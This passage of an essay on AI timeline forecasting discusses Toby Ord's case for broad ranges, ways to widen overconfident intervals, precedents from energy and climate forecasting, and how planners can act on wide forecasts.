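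His first reason is that well-informed people still disagree. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in early 2025 that AI amounting to a country of geniuses would arrive "almost certainly no later than 2030". Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. To hold a narrow range around either date, you have to think your peers on the other side are very unlikely to see things more clearly than you do. Ord says that actually happens half the time. (This assumes they really are peers, which is as open to dispute here as it is for AI risk.)

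His second reason is that many of the leading forecasters are very unsure. Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines, thinks 2028 is the most likely year for AI to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gives only a 27% chance that this will happen by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% range runs from 2027 to some time after 2050.

The second reason slightly weakens the first. If Kokotajlo gives a 10% chance to dates after 2050, he and Erdil disagree less than their medians suggest. Ord thinks part of the dispute is between people describing different parts of similar distributions. One side stresses that AI could transform the world within a few years, and the other that it will more likely take ten or twenty, which can both be right. So the essay is a stronger argument against planning around a single year than against the ranges of forecasters like Kokotajlo,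 which are already broad.

Ord's own 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years, with a median of 2038. These are the three forecasts, in years from when each was made, alongside a typical AI researcher's range from the 2023 survey. The ranges are for different milestones.

| Forecaster | 10% | Median | 90% | Far end divided by near end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical AI researcher (HLMI) | 5 | 20 | 50 | 10 |
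| Kokotajlo | 1 | 4 | 25 or more | 25 or more |
| Ord | 3 | 12 | 100 | 33 |

Ord's range is about four times as wide as Kokotajlo's in years, but the two are nearly the same width in proportion to the time remaining. They differ mostly in that Ord's is later. Both are much wider than the typical researcher's range.

### Planning with a broad range

Kokotajlo's distribution implies a 28% chance that transformative AI arrives during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next term, 13% during the one after and 24% during later ones. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would have about a two-in-three chance of planning for the wrong one.

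Ord therefore wants people to hedge against an early arrival, when the world will be least prepared, without planning only for that case. He thinks governments hedge far too little. People who already work on AI risk may hedge too much and neglect projects that take years to produce results, such as founding a research field or rising through a government department. A book, for example, needs about five years to have an effect. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI arriving within five years at one in five, so a book project keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had.

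He admits that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which makes immediate work more valuable. For people whose best option would take five to ten years to produce results, he guesses that it would still be best about half the time after accounting for timelines.

A later arrival also means a less familiar world. By 2035, the leading AI companies and the balance between the United States and China may be different, and public feeling about AI may be much stronger. So Ord is less keen on plans that depend on who holds power today.

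He also warns against two misuses of the argument. One is waiting for the date to become clearer, which it probably won't until it is too late to do much. The other is choosing the most convenient date from the wide range that experts find credible. He compares this to a mayor who learns that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts find that credible too. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he says the town should instead have an evacuation plan in case the volcano erupts within a year, and start building earthworks to divert the lava in case the eruption is ten years away.

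### Deriving a widening factor

Suppose a forecaster's 80% ranges contain the truth only half the time, and her errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). In a normal distribution, 80% of errors fall within 1.28 standard deviations of the centre and 50% fall within 0.67. The ends of her ranges are therefore only 0.67 standard deviations from the centre, when they should be 1.28 away. To correct them, she should multiply the distance from the centre to each end by a widening factor of 1.28 / 0.67, or about 1.9.

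For dates, the calculation works better on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps represent equal multiplications. Suppose a forecaster's median is 5 years away and their 80% range is 2.5 to 10 years. Each end is one doubling from the median. After widening, each end should be 1.9 doublings away, a factor of 2^1.9, or about 3.7. Dividing and multiplying 5 years by that factor gives a new range of about 1.3 to 19 years.

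On an ordinary scale, the method can produce impossible dates. The near end of the typical researcher's range for HLMI is 15 years below the median. Multiplying that distance by 1.9 gives 28.5 years, so the widened range would begin more than eight years before the survey. On the logarithmic scale, the widened range runs from 1.4 to 114 years after the survey.

Widening makes the extremes more important for planning. In the first example, the forecaster originally gave a 10% chance that AI would arrive within 2.5 years and a 10% chance that it would take more than 10 years. Widening raises both chances to 25%, which strengthens the case for both emergency measures and ten-year projects.

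On a logarithmic scale, Ord's range is about 1.5 times as wide as the researchers'. His position therefore amounts to roughly the correction the formula gives if researchers' 80% ranges contain the truth 60% of the time.

### Heavier tails and misplaced centres

The factor of 1.9 depends on errors following a normal distribution, in which very large errors are extremely rare. Real forecasting errors often have heavier tails, meaning that very large errors are more common.

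Suppose instead that the chance of a miss halves each time the range grows by its original half-width. The original range misses half the time, and a range twice as wide misses a quarter of the time. To cut the chance of a miss to 20%, the forecaster must multiply the half-width by 2.3, which turns 2.5 to 10 years into 1 to 25 years. If she multiplied it by only 1.9, her ranges would contain the truth 73% of the time instead of 80%.

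The gap grows for ranges meant to be nearly certain. Her corrected 95% range would run from 8 months to 37 years under the normal distribution, and from 3 months to 100 years with the heavier tails. So no single multiplier corrects every part of a distribution, and none helps where a forecaster has given a probability of exactly zero. The widened curve also assigns no probability to AI never arriving, unless she adds that separately.

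A misplaced centre causes a different problem. Suppose the range of 2.5 to 10 years is wide enough, but the median should have been 10 years instead of 5. The range would contain the truth about half the time, so a forecaster who looked only at the hit rate would widen it by a factor of 1.9 on a log scale. The new range, 1.3 to 19 years, would contain the truth about 88% of the time, which would look like a success, but it would include dates that have almost no chance of being right. Moving the original range to 5 to 20 years would give exactly 80%, and the far end would be only four times the near end instead of fourteen times.

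A widened range may also still miss the true value. As Berkeley Lab recounts, a 1972 US government study assumed that the country's energy use would keep growing by 3.6% a year and forecast 201 exajoules for 2000, but the actual figure was 105. A range of 20% either side of the forecast, widened by a factor of 1.9, would have run from 125 to 277 exajoules, which is still too high. The error came from extending a trend that didn't last, which is also the main worry about timeline models built on METR's time horizons.

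### Correcting energy projections from past errors

*Quantifying the credibility of energy projections from trends in past data* (Shlyakhter, Kammen and colleagues, 1994) measured energy forecasters' errors directly by comparing official projections for more than 170 parts of the US energy sector with what happened. The projections were made in 1983, 1985 and 1987 for 1990, and included low, central and high estimates. The forecasters gave no probability for the range between low and high, so the team treated it as a 68% range, one standard deviation either side of the centre. Assuming a higher probability would have made the forecasters look worse.

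Large errors were far more common than they would be under a normal distribution. The 1987 projections were somewhat more accurate than the 1983 ones because they covered a shorter period, but their ranges were also narrower, so outcomes fell outside them about as often. Projections for larger sectors of the economy did no better than those for smaller sectors, although one would expect them to be more reliable.

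Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, proposes a correction for understated uncertainty. He assumes that the central estimate is right on average but that the true standard deviation exceeds the stated one by a factor that varies from case to case. A parameter, *u*, sets how much that factor varies. When *u* is zero, errors follow the normal distribution, and when it is 1 or more, the tails are much heavier. Physics measurements fit a *u* of about 1, and energy and population projections fit a *u* of about 3.

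With *u* = 3, his formula implies that the supposed 68% ranges contained the truth only about 30% of the time. They would have to be three times as wide to reach 68%, and a 95% range would have to be about four times as wide. Even these factors may be too small, because Shlyakhter left out about a quarter of the energy cases. He explains in a longer account, *Statistics of Past Errors as a Source of Safety Factors*, that their errors were too extreme for the model to fit. If they count as misses, the hit rate falls to about 22%.

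Shlyakhter recommends inflating stated uncertainties by default safety factors taken from the relevant historical data. The energy data suit this well because they include hundreds of resolved forecasts of the same kind. Shlyakhter found that these forecasts were too high about as often as too low, so the ranges needed widening more than moving.

### How the IPCC relabelled its ranges

Climate scientists can't wait for outcomes in 2100, so they rely more on judgement. The IPCC (2013), the United Nations panel that reviews climate science, had projections from dozens of models. For the highest-emissions scenario, the middle 90% of models projected between 2.6°C and 4.8°C of warming by the end of the century compared with 1986–2005. The panel called this range "likely", which its *Summary for Policymakers* (2013) defines as a probability of 66% to 100%, instead of assigning it a 90% probability.

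The panel did this because the spread of the models leaves out some uncertainty, including some about how much greenhouse gases and other influences change the planet's energy balance. If "likely" meant exactly 66%, a true 90% range would be about 1.7 times as wide, or roughly 1.8°C to 5.6°C. The panel didn't calculate such a range, and the factor would be smaller if "likely" meant a higher probability. The IPCC describes its likely ranges as expert assessments, not probabilistic ones.

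The panel's previous assessment had used a fixed range, from 40% below the models' average to 60% above it. The upper side was longer partly because warming might cause land and oceans to absorb less carbon. The panel dropped this rule in 2013. The new scenarios specified how much carbon dioxide would be in the air, which removed that source of uncertainty. The rule was also too narrow for the lowest-emissions scenario, where the average warming was 1.0°C. It would have given a range of 0.6°C to 1.6°C, but the models ranged from 0.3°C to 1.7°C. Natural variation doesn't shrink in proportion to warming, so it makes up more of the uncertainty when there is little warming.

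AI forecasters could follow the panel and relabel their ranges instead of widening them. If a forecaster gives an 80% range of 2.5 to 10 years, but such ranges contain the true value only half the time, she can keep the range and call it a 50% range. She needs to know the hit rate to do this, but not the shape of the tails, which she would need to calculate a new 80% range.

### The borrowed hit rate

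The hit rate is the weakest part of the argument for any particular widening factor. Shlyakhter could take his from earlier energy projections. AI forecasters have no such record for human-level AI, so they have to use a hit rate from another subject. The table applies hit rates from studies of other questions to the range of 2.5 to 10 years. Its widening factors assume normally distributed errors.

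| Source of the hit rate | Stated | Actual | Widening factor | Corrected range in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey, five benchmarks | 80% | 81% | 1.0 | 2.5 to 10 |
| AI Digest survey, all seven questions | 80% | 77% | 1.1 | 2.4 to 10.5 |
| Laboratory, ends judged separately | 80% | 57% | 1.6 | 1.6 to 15 |
| Laboratory, range given directly | 80% | 39% | 2.5 | 0.9 to 29 |
| Exchange rates, lowest hit rate | 90% | 40% | 3.1 | 0.6 to 44 |

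The AI Digest survey is closest in subject, but its forecasts covered only a year. The laboratory experiment in which people judged each end of a range separately is closest in method to AI Impacts' fixed-probabilities format, but forecasting human-level AI is a very different task from answering questions in a laboratory. People who study AI for a living may know more about how wrong they could be, though they may also be more attached to their own theories.

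The hit rate is probably lower for distant events than for next year's benchmarks. In the invented example of the forecaster who learned only from one-year questions, it fell to 51% at 25 years, so 50% is a reasonable figure for illustrating the method. Neither that figure nor the widening factor of 1.9 that follows from it is a measurement, so a forecaster who prefers 1.3 or 2.5 can't be shown to be wrong.

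Some forecasters have also widened their ranges already, as Lifland did with the range his model produced. Widening such a range again by a factor taken from untrained laboratory subjects would correct for overconfidence twice. The factor should come from people who made their forecasts in a similar way.

### A probability has no width

A hit rate is not enough to correct a risk estimate, because a single probability can't be widened the way a range can. A forecaster who thinks her probability is overconfident must decide which reference value to move it toward. At least three values could serve: 50%, a base rate and the average opinion of experts.

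The table shows where three estimates end up if each moves halfway to the reference value, where halfway is the geometric mean of the two odds. The first two estimates are the final medians of the sceptics and the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration. The base rate of 0.01% is invented, and 5% is the median answer from AI researchers in the 2023 survey.

| Original estimate | Towards 50% | Towards a base rate of 0.01% | Towards the experts' 5% |
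|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 3.3% | 0.03% | 0.8% |
| 20% | 33% | 0.5% | 10% |
| 95% | 81% | 4% | 50% |

Depending on the reference value, someone who puts the risk at 20% should become more worried, somewhat less worried or hardly worried at all, and any of these corrections could seem humble.

Moving a forecast towards 50% treats "yes" and "no" alike, but the result depends on how the forecaster divides up the possibilities. Suppose she gives a 5% chance to extinction caused by AI, 1% to extinction from another cause and 94% to no extinction. If she moves each probability halfway to 50% in log odds, she gets 19%, 9% and 80%, which add up to 108%. An even split would be 33% each with three possible outcomes, and 10% each with ten.

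A base rate avoids this problem but depends on which events count as similar. The sceptics start from the idea that the world usually changes slowly, which suggests a very low rate, while the concerned group starts from the extinction of large mammals, which suggests a much higher one. Choosing a base rate therefore means taking a side in the argument, although the correction was supposed to be neutral.

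A forecaster can use the expert average without settling that argument, but the result depends on which experts she chooses and how she pools their estimates. If the experts share a mistake, moving towards their average spreads it. If she had a long record of resolved forecasts, she wouldn't need any of this, because she could look up how often the events she had called 5% likely happened and use that number instead.

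The date is the part of a risk estimate that can be widened. Widening it raises the estimated risk in the near future and slightly lowers it over a longer period. Suppose a forecaster thinks transformative AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe as soon as it arrives, and her 80% range for its arrival is 2.5 to 10 years from now. She should put the risk at about 0.5% over the next two years and 9.9% over the next twenty. If she widens the range to 1.3 to 19 years and changes nothing else, the two-year risk rises to 1.9% and the twenty-year risk falls to 9.1%.

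## What uniform widening loses

It rains in Phoenix on about one day in ten, so a forecaster there could say "10%" every morning and be calibrated, but nobody could use her forecast to decide when to carry an umbrella. Suppose a colleague studies satellite pictures, says 40% on a fifth of days and 2.5% on the rest, and is also calibrated. The colleague's average Brier score is 0.068, which is better than the first forecaster's 0.09, and people know which days are more likely to be rainy.

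Widening the second forecaster's forecasts makes them more like the first's. This is why Gneiting and colleagues want the sharpest forecast that is still calibrated. They tested the idea on 5,136 forecasts of wind speed two hours ahead at a wind farm on the Oregon-Washington border.

| Method | 90% ranges that contained the wind speed | Average width (metres per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Latest speed, with a spread taken from recent errors | 89.2% | 7.51 |
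| Statistical model of the site's own record | 90.4% | 6.55 |
| Model that also uses nearby weather towers | 88.4% | 5.31 |

All three methods are close to calibrated, but the third gives much narrower ranges because it uses more information. If an operator had thought those ranges looked overconfident and widened them to match the first method's, they would have contained the wind speed about 97% of the time, assuming normally distributed errors. That is more often than she asked for, and she would have lost the precision that the extra measurements provided.

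In *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues call a method sharp only if its ranges are narrower on average than those of a naive forecast, such as one based on the historical record. Human-level AI has no historical record, so it is hard to say how wide a range must be before it contains no information.

### The price of the wrong width

A hit rate is a bad target on its own. Someone who wants 90% of her ranges to contain the true value can give nine ranges too wide to miss and one certain to miss. In the discussion of *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, one participant points out that rewarding narrow ranges as well raises the question of how large to make the reward. If it is too large, people will give narrower ranges than they believe in.

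The log score offers one answer, at least for forecasters who give a full distribution. Suppose errors follow a normal distribution and a forecaster has the right centre, but her stated standard deviation is *k* times the correct one. Her expected log score is then worse than it could be by

ln *k* + 1/(2*k*²) − 1/2

The first term increases as the forecast spreads probability more thinly, and the second increases as the outcome falls farther from the centre relative to the stated width. The loss is in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

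| Size of the mistake | Loss if too wide | Loss if too narrow |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 1.5 times | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| 1.9 times | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| 3 times | 0.65 | 2.90 |
| 3.6 times | 0.82 | 4.70 |

A forecaster who loses 0.28 nats typically gives the actual outcome about three quarters of the probability density she should have. If she loses 0.66 nats, she gives it about half the density she should have.

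A range that is too narrow always lowers a forecaster's expected score more than one that is too wide by the same factor, so it makes sense to err on the wide side. If her range is either right or 1.9 times too narrow, widening it by a factor of 1.9 improves her expected score as long as she thinks there is at least a 30% chance that it is too narrow. Even if she thinks it is equally likely to be 1.9 times too narrow or 1.9 times too wide, she should widen it by a factor of about 1.4.

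But this argument fails when a range is already wide enough. If a range is already 1.9 times too wide, widening it by another factor of 1.9 raises the loss from 0.28 to 0.82 nats. Ranges from forecasters who have deliberately allowed for their own overconfidence could already be too wide, and so could ranges made by averaging calibrated forecasts. The AI Digest respondents' ranges for benchmark scores were about right, so widening them by a factor of 1.9 would add about 0.28 nats of loss.

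Single probabilities show a similar asymmetry. Someone who gives a 10% chance to events that happen 1% of the time loses 0.07 nats, while someone who gives 1% to events that happen 10% of the time loses 0.14.

Moderate widening is also much less harmful than ignoring what one knows. In the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, the forecaster who used the state of the atmosphere had an average log score of 1.41, against 1.75 for the one who ignored it (lower is better). If the first forecaster had kept her centres but made her ranges as wide as the second's, she would have lost only about 0.10 of that 0.34 advantage. Most of it came from where she centred her ranges. An AI forecaster with good reasons for her median can therefore widen her range somewhat and still keep most of the benefit of what she knows, but this is less true of one whose median is a guess.

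### Rounding off geopolitical forecasts

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, measured how much vagueness worsens real forecasts. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 questions about world politics between 2011 and 2015, in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. To imitate analysts who use words instead of numbers, they divided the scale from 0% to 100% into equal categories and rounded each forecast to the middle of its category.

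The two-category scale roughly matches phrases like "we judge that", which imply only that something is likely true. The three-category scale matches low, moderate and high confidence. The seven-category scale matches phrases from "remote" to "almost certain" that US intelligence analysts have used. The table shows how much worse the average Brier score became.

| Forecasters | Seven categories | Three | Two |
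|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 6% | 15% |
| Trained, working in groups | 3% | 18% | 49% |
| Superforecasters | 40% | 236% | 562% |
| Everyone | 2% | 12% | 31% |

The best forecasters lost the most, because the distinctions that rounding removed were real. But the percentages make their losses look larger than they were. Suppose a superforecaster gives a 2% chance to something that doesn't happen. Rounding to two categories changes her 2% to 25% and raises her Brier score from 0.0004 to 0.0625, which is more than 150 times as high but still a good score. The superforecasters' median losses were smaller, at 10%, 55% and 142%.

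The result most relevant to AI risk concerns small probabilities. With seven categories, every estimate below about 14% is rounded to 7%. For forecasters as a whole, this improved the median Brier score by 0.5% and the median log score by 7.5%, apparently because their very low estimates were too low often enough that rounding them up helped. But it made superforecasters' median Brier score 32% worse and their log score 55% worse.

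Many estimates of AI-caused extinction fall into this lowest category. The superforecasters' 0.38%, the tournament experts' 3% and the AI researchers' 5% would all become 7%. That may or may not be an improvement, depending on whether people forecasting extinction are more like the superforecasters in this study or more like everyone else. We can't tell from this study, because its forecasts were made an average of only 76 days before the question closed, and Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that their data don't cover forecasts several years ahead.

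Rounding also differs from widening because it can't be reversed. After someone rounds 1% and 12% to 7%, nobody can recover the original numbers. But if a forecaster multiplies the width of all her ranges by 1.9 and says so, a reader who disagrees can divide by 1.9. The information is lost only if she doesn't disclose the factor, or if a survey combines ranges that people have widened by different, undisclosed amounts.

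Vagueness can mislead people as well as deprive them of information. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately agreed that the plan had about a 30% chance of success. Their written report gave it "a fair chance", which President Kennedy took to mean the odds were good.

### Why people ask for narrow ranges

Even if forecasters gave suitably wide ranges, their audience might prefer narrower ones. Yaniv and Foster, in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), asked people to choose between two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, one of 140 to 150 and the other of 50 to 300. Participants knew that the correct answer was 159, which only the second range contained, but 90% preferred the first.

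This makes some sense. The narrow range missed by nine countries and would have given a reader a good idea of the size of the UN, while the wide one would have added little to what she knew. Similarly, if human-level AI arrived in 2033, a forecaster who had said "2028 to 2031" would probably get more credit than one who had said "2027 to 2126", and would have been more helpful to anyone deciding what to do in 2026. But the first forecaster would also have claimed a precision she didn't have, and her next narrow range might miss by decades.

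People also give ranges narrower than they think justified. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) let people choose how precisely to answer, and found that they often gave answers too precise to meet their own standard for confidence, particularly when they knew little. When people could answer "don't know", some did so to avoid choosing between an informative answer and one they were confident in. So part of the overprecision in AI forecasts may come from trying to be informative. If so, forecasters could correct that part by asking themselves what they would bet on.

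The preference for narrow ranges may not hold everywhere. Isengildina and Mattos (2015) studied interval forecasts in agricultural economics and found that coverage (whether the range contains the outcome) was the most important characteristic, followed by width. People with money at stake might reasonably care more about an outcome falling outside the range than people answering a quiz do, and governments preparing for AI are more like the first group.

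### What a planner can learn from a broad forecast

Ord imagines a policymaker who looks at Kokotajlo's distribution and concludes that Kokotajlo has no idea when advanced AI will arrive. Ord thinks this is a better summary than "four years", which most people would take to mean three to five years, but concedes that it understates how much information the distribution contains.

Splitting the forecast by US presidential term shows how much information it contains. The third column of the table below gives the chance of arrival in each term if AI hasn't arrived before that term starts. The last column approximates the original forecast widened by a factor of 1.9 on a logarithmic scale, using interpolation between Kokotajlo's published figures.

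| AI arrives during | Kokotajlo | If it hasn't arrived earlier | Kokotajlo, widened |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current term, to January 2029 | 28% | 28% | 37% |
| The next term | 35% | 49% | 19% |
| The term after that | 13% | 35% | 7% |
| Later, or never | 24% | | 37% |

Under the original forecast, the next administration is the most likely to be in office when the technology arrives. If the current term ends without it, the chance that it will arrive in the next one rises to about half. An official might therefore put particular effort into briefing candidates and writing plans that survive a change of government. A programme that won't be ready until 2037 has only about a one in four chance of being finished before the technology arrives.

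Widening the forecast cuts the chance of arrival in the next term almost in half and raises the chances of arrival in the current term and of a long wait, so the official no longer has a reason to concentrate on the next administration. She will spread her efforts badly if Kokotajlo's original distribution is about right, but will avoid putting too much weight on 2029 to 2033 if it is too narrow. Under both forecasts, the chance of arrival in the current term is more than one in four, and arrival before 2033 is more likely than not.

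By contrast, the 2026 International AI Safety Report describes possible futures that run from a plateau in AI progress to rapid acceleration. That range is very unlikely to be wrong. But without some idea of how likely each part of it is, a reader can't tell whether a plateau is as likely as not or only a remote possibility, and those call for different budgets. Kokotajlo's distribution covers nearly as many possibilities and also assigns them probabilities.

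### Does a broad forecast mean broad plans?

The most substantial objection in the forum discussions of Ord's essay came from a reader who accepted his broad distribution but disagreed with what he wanted people to do with it. The reader put a 25% chance on the full automation of AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five. Despite this uncertainty, the reader thought most people working on AI risk should concentrate on short timelines.

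The main reason was leverage. If AI arrives soon, less will have changed by then, so it is easier to plan for. The reader also thought that early arrival would be more dangerous, so useful work could prevent more harm. Work aimed at short timelines also tends to remain useful if AI comes later, whereas a ten-year project is of little use if AI comes in three years.

A simple calculation shows how much leverage this argument requires. Ord gives a 20% chance that transformative AI will arrive within five years. Suppose one project helps only if AI arrives by then, and another helps only if it doesn't. The first is the better choice if it would do more than four times as much good in its scenario as the second would in the other. If the first project also does half as much good as the second when AI arrives late, it needs to do only more than twice as much good when AI arrives early as the second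 does when AI arrives late. At a 50% chance of arrival within five years, the first project needs no advantage.

So people can't decide how to divide their work just from knowing that a forecast is broad. Two people with the same distribution could sensibly make opposite choices because they disagree about leverage. The reader who made the objection said the best counterargument was that some work on making the long-term future go well has more leverage when there is more time.

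Others questioned whether planning for early arrival is harmless if AI arrives late. One pointed out that AI companies have used short timelines to justify building powerful systems, arguing that someone careful should be in the lead. If that speeds up the race, it does damage that remains even if AI arrives late.

Another reader disputed Ord's view that people who already work on AI risk hedge heavily against early arrival. This reader had seen almost no research on how, if AI came soon, anyone would solve problems other than alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend). If that's right, many people may say they have short timelines while working on projects that only make sense with long ones.

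Readers also objected that Ord's threshold combines AI that could take over the world with AI that doubles the rate of technological progress, when the two could be years apart. Some of the width in a range for "transformative AI" could then come from not having decided which event to forecast. Ord replied that with a precise milestone, such as AI being able to do 99% of remote jobs, the forecaster has to work out how hard the last 1% of those jobs are, and then make a second forecast of how the milestone relates to the dangers people care about.

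A campaigner for pausing AI development has made the broader criticism that timelines matter little if a plan works whenever AI arrives. The campaigner argues that each time a new model comes out, people abandon good projects that would produce results in 2029 for worse ones that would produce them sooner. That is a good argument against reacting to small changes in a median forecast. But it doesn't help someone choose between projects that depend on when AI arrives, and as one person replied, forecasts have helped persuade governments to take notice of AI.

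### Widening only where it helps

Forecasters can allow for overconfidence without applying the same factor to everything, most obviously by widening the parts of a forecast with the least evidence. Suppose a forecaster estimates how long AI will take to pass a demanding benchmark, with a standard deviation of one year, and how much longer it will take to do most human work, with a standard deviation of two years. She has a good record on benchmarks but no record on the second question, so she multiplies only the second standard deviation by 1.9. If the two errors are independent, the standard deviation for the final date rises from 2.2 years to 3.9, compared with 4.2 if she had widened both.

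The two final ranges are almost the same, but her benchmark forecast stays narrow, so people can plan around it and check it within a few years. She has also told them which step she distrusts. A forecaster can also widen just one end of a range, as Lifland did when he moved his 90% date much further than his median.

Conditional forecasts preserve even more information. A 25% chance of human-level AI by 2030 might be the average of a 40% chance if investment keeps growing and a 10% chance if it stalls, with both equally likely. Anyone who sees the separate estimates can adjust the forecast as investment changes. Sarma and colleagues recommend building forecasts around conditional questions, because a government that knows only that an event has a 20% chance can't tell whether its own actions would change that chance.

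Conditional forecasts are easy to misread, however. Investors might pull out because AI had disappointed them, in which case AI would arrive late whatever a government did about investment. To learn what a policy would achieve, the forecaster has to estimate what would happen if the government adopted it, not just what tends to happen in worlds where it does.

A pooled forecast needs a note explaining how the pollster combined the answers, so that readers don't widen an average that already reflects the group's disagreement. Publishing the individual answers as well lets readers try other ways of combining them.

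For single probabilities, *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* suggests giving the exact number and saying how easily it might change. If someone thinks there is a 12% chance that the UN will declare a famine in South Sudan this year, she could say 12% and add that a day's research would be as likely to move her to 4% as to 20%, instead of saying "about 10%" or "pretty unlikely" to avoid sounding too sure. This lets a listener tell a guess from a considered estimate, and the listener can check it, since the average of her later estimates has to be 12%. An AI researcher could do the same with a 5% risk of extinction.

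Forecasts can also help planners decide which situations to prepare for. Sarma and colleagues compare AI to a crisis over Taiwan or an attack like 9/11, which governments plan for even when they think the chance is low. They recommend choosing scenarios that are plausible, serious and hard to deal with, especially those that nobody has prepared for. They argue that having options ready for several futures matters more than debating exact probabilities. This is sensible when plans are cheap, but a government can't prepare equally for every plausible scenario when preparations are expensive, and it will need at least rough probabilities to decide how much to spend on each.

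Sarma and colleagues also want governments to decide in advance what evidence would make them reconsider. Safety measures should follow what AI systems can do, while help for workers can follow observed effects on jobs. Their proposed triggers for dropping the assumptions behind longer timelines include AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own and the automation of more than half of AI research.

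The first trigger could be met soon. If "several weeks" means at least 80 hours of skilled human work, it is 2.3 doublings beyond the 16-hour time horizon that METR published as a minimum in May 2026. AI would reach it in about seven months on the faster of METR's two trends and in about fifteen on the slower. Both estimates use METR's 50% success rate, and a government might want far more reliable performance before acting. But Sarma and colleagues warn that if AI becomes transformative before the end of the decade, a government that reviews the evidence only once a year could find out too late to act.
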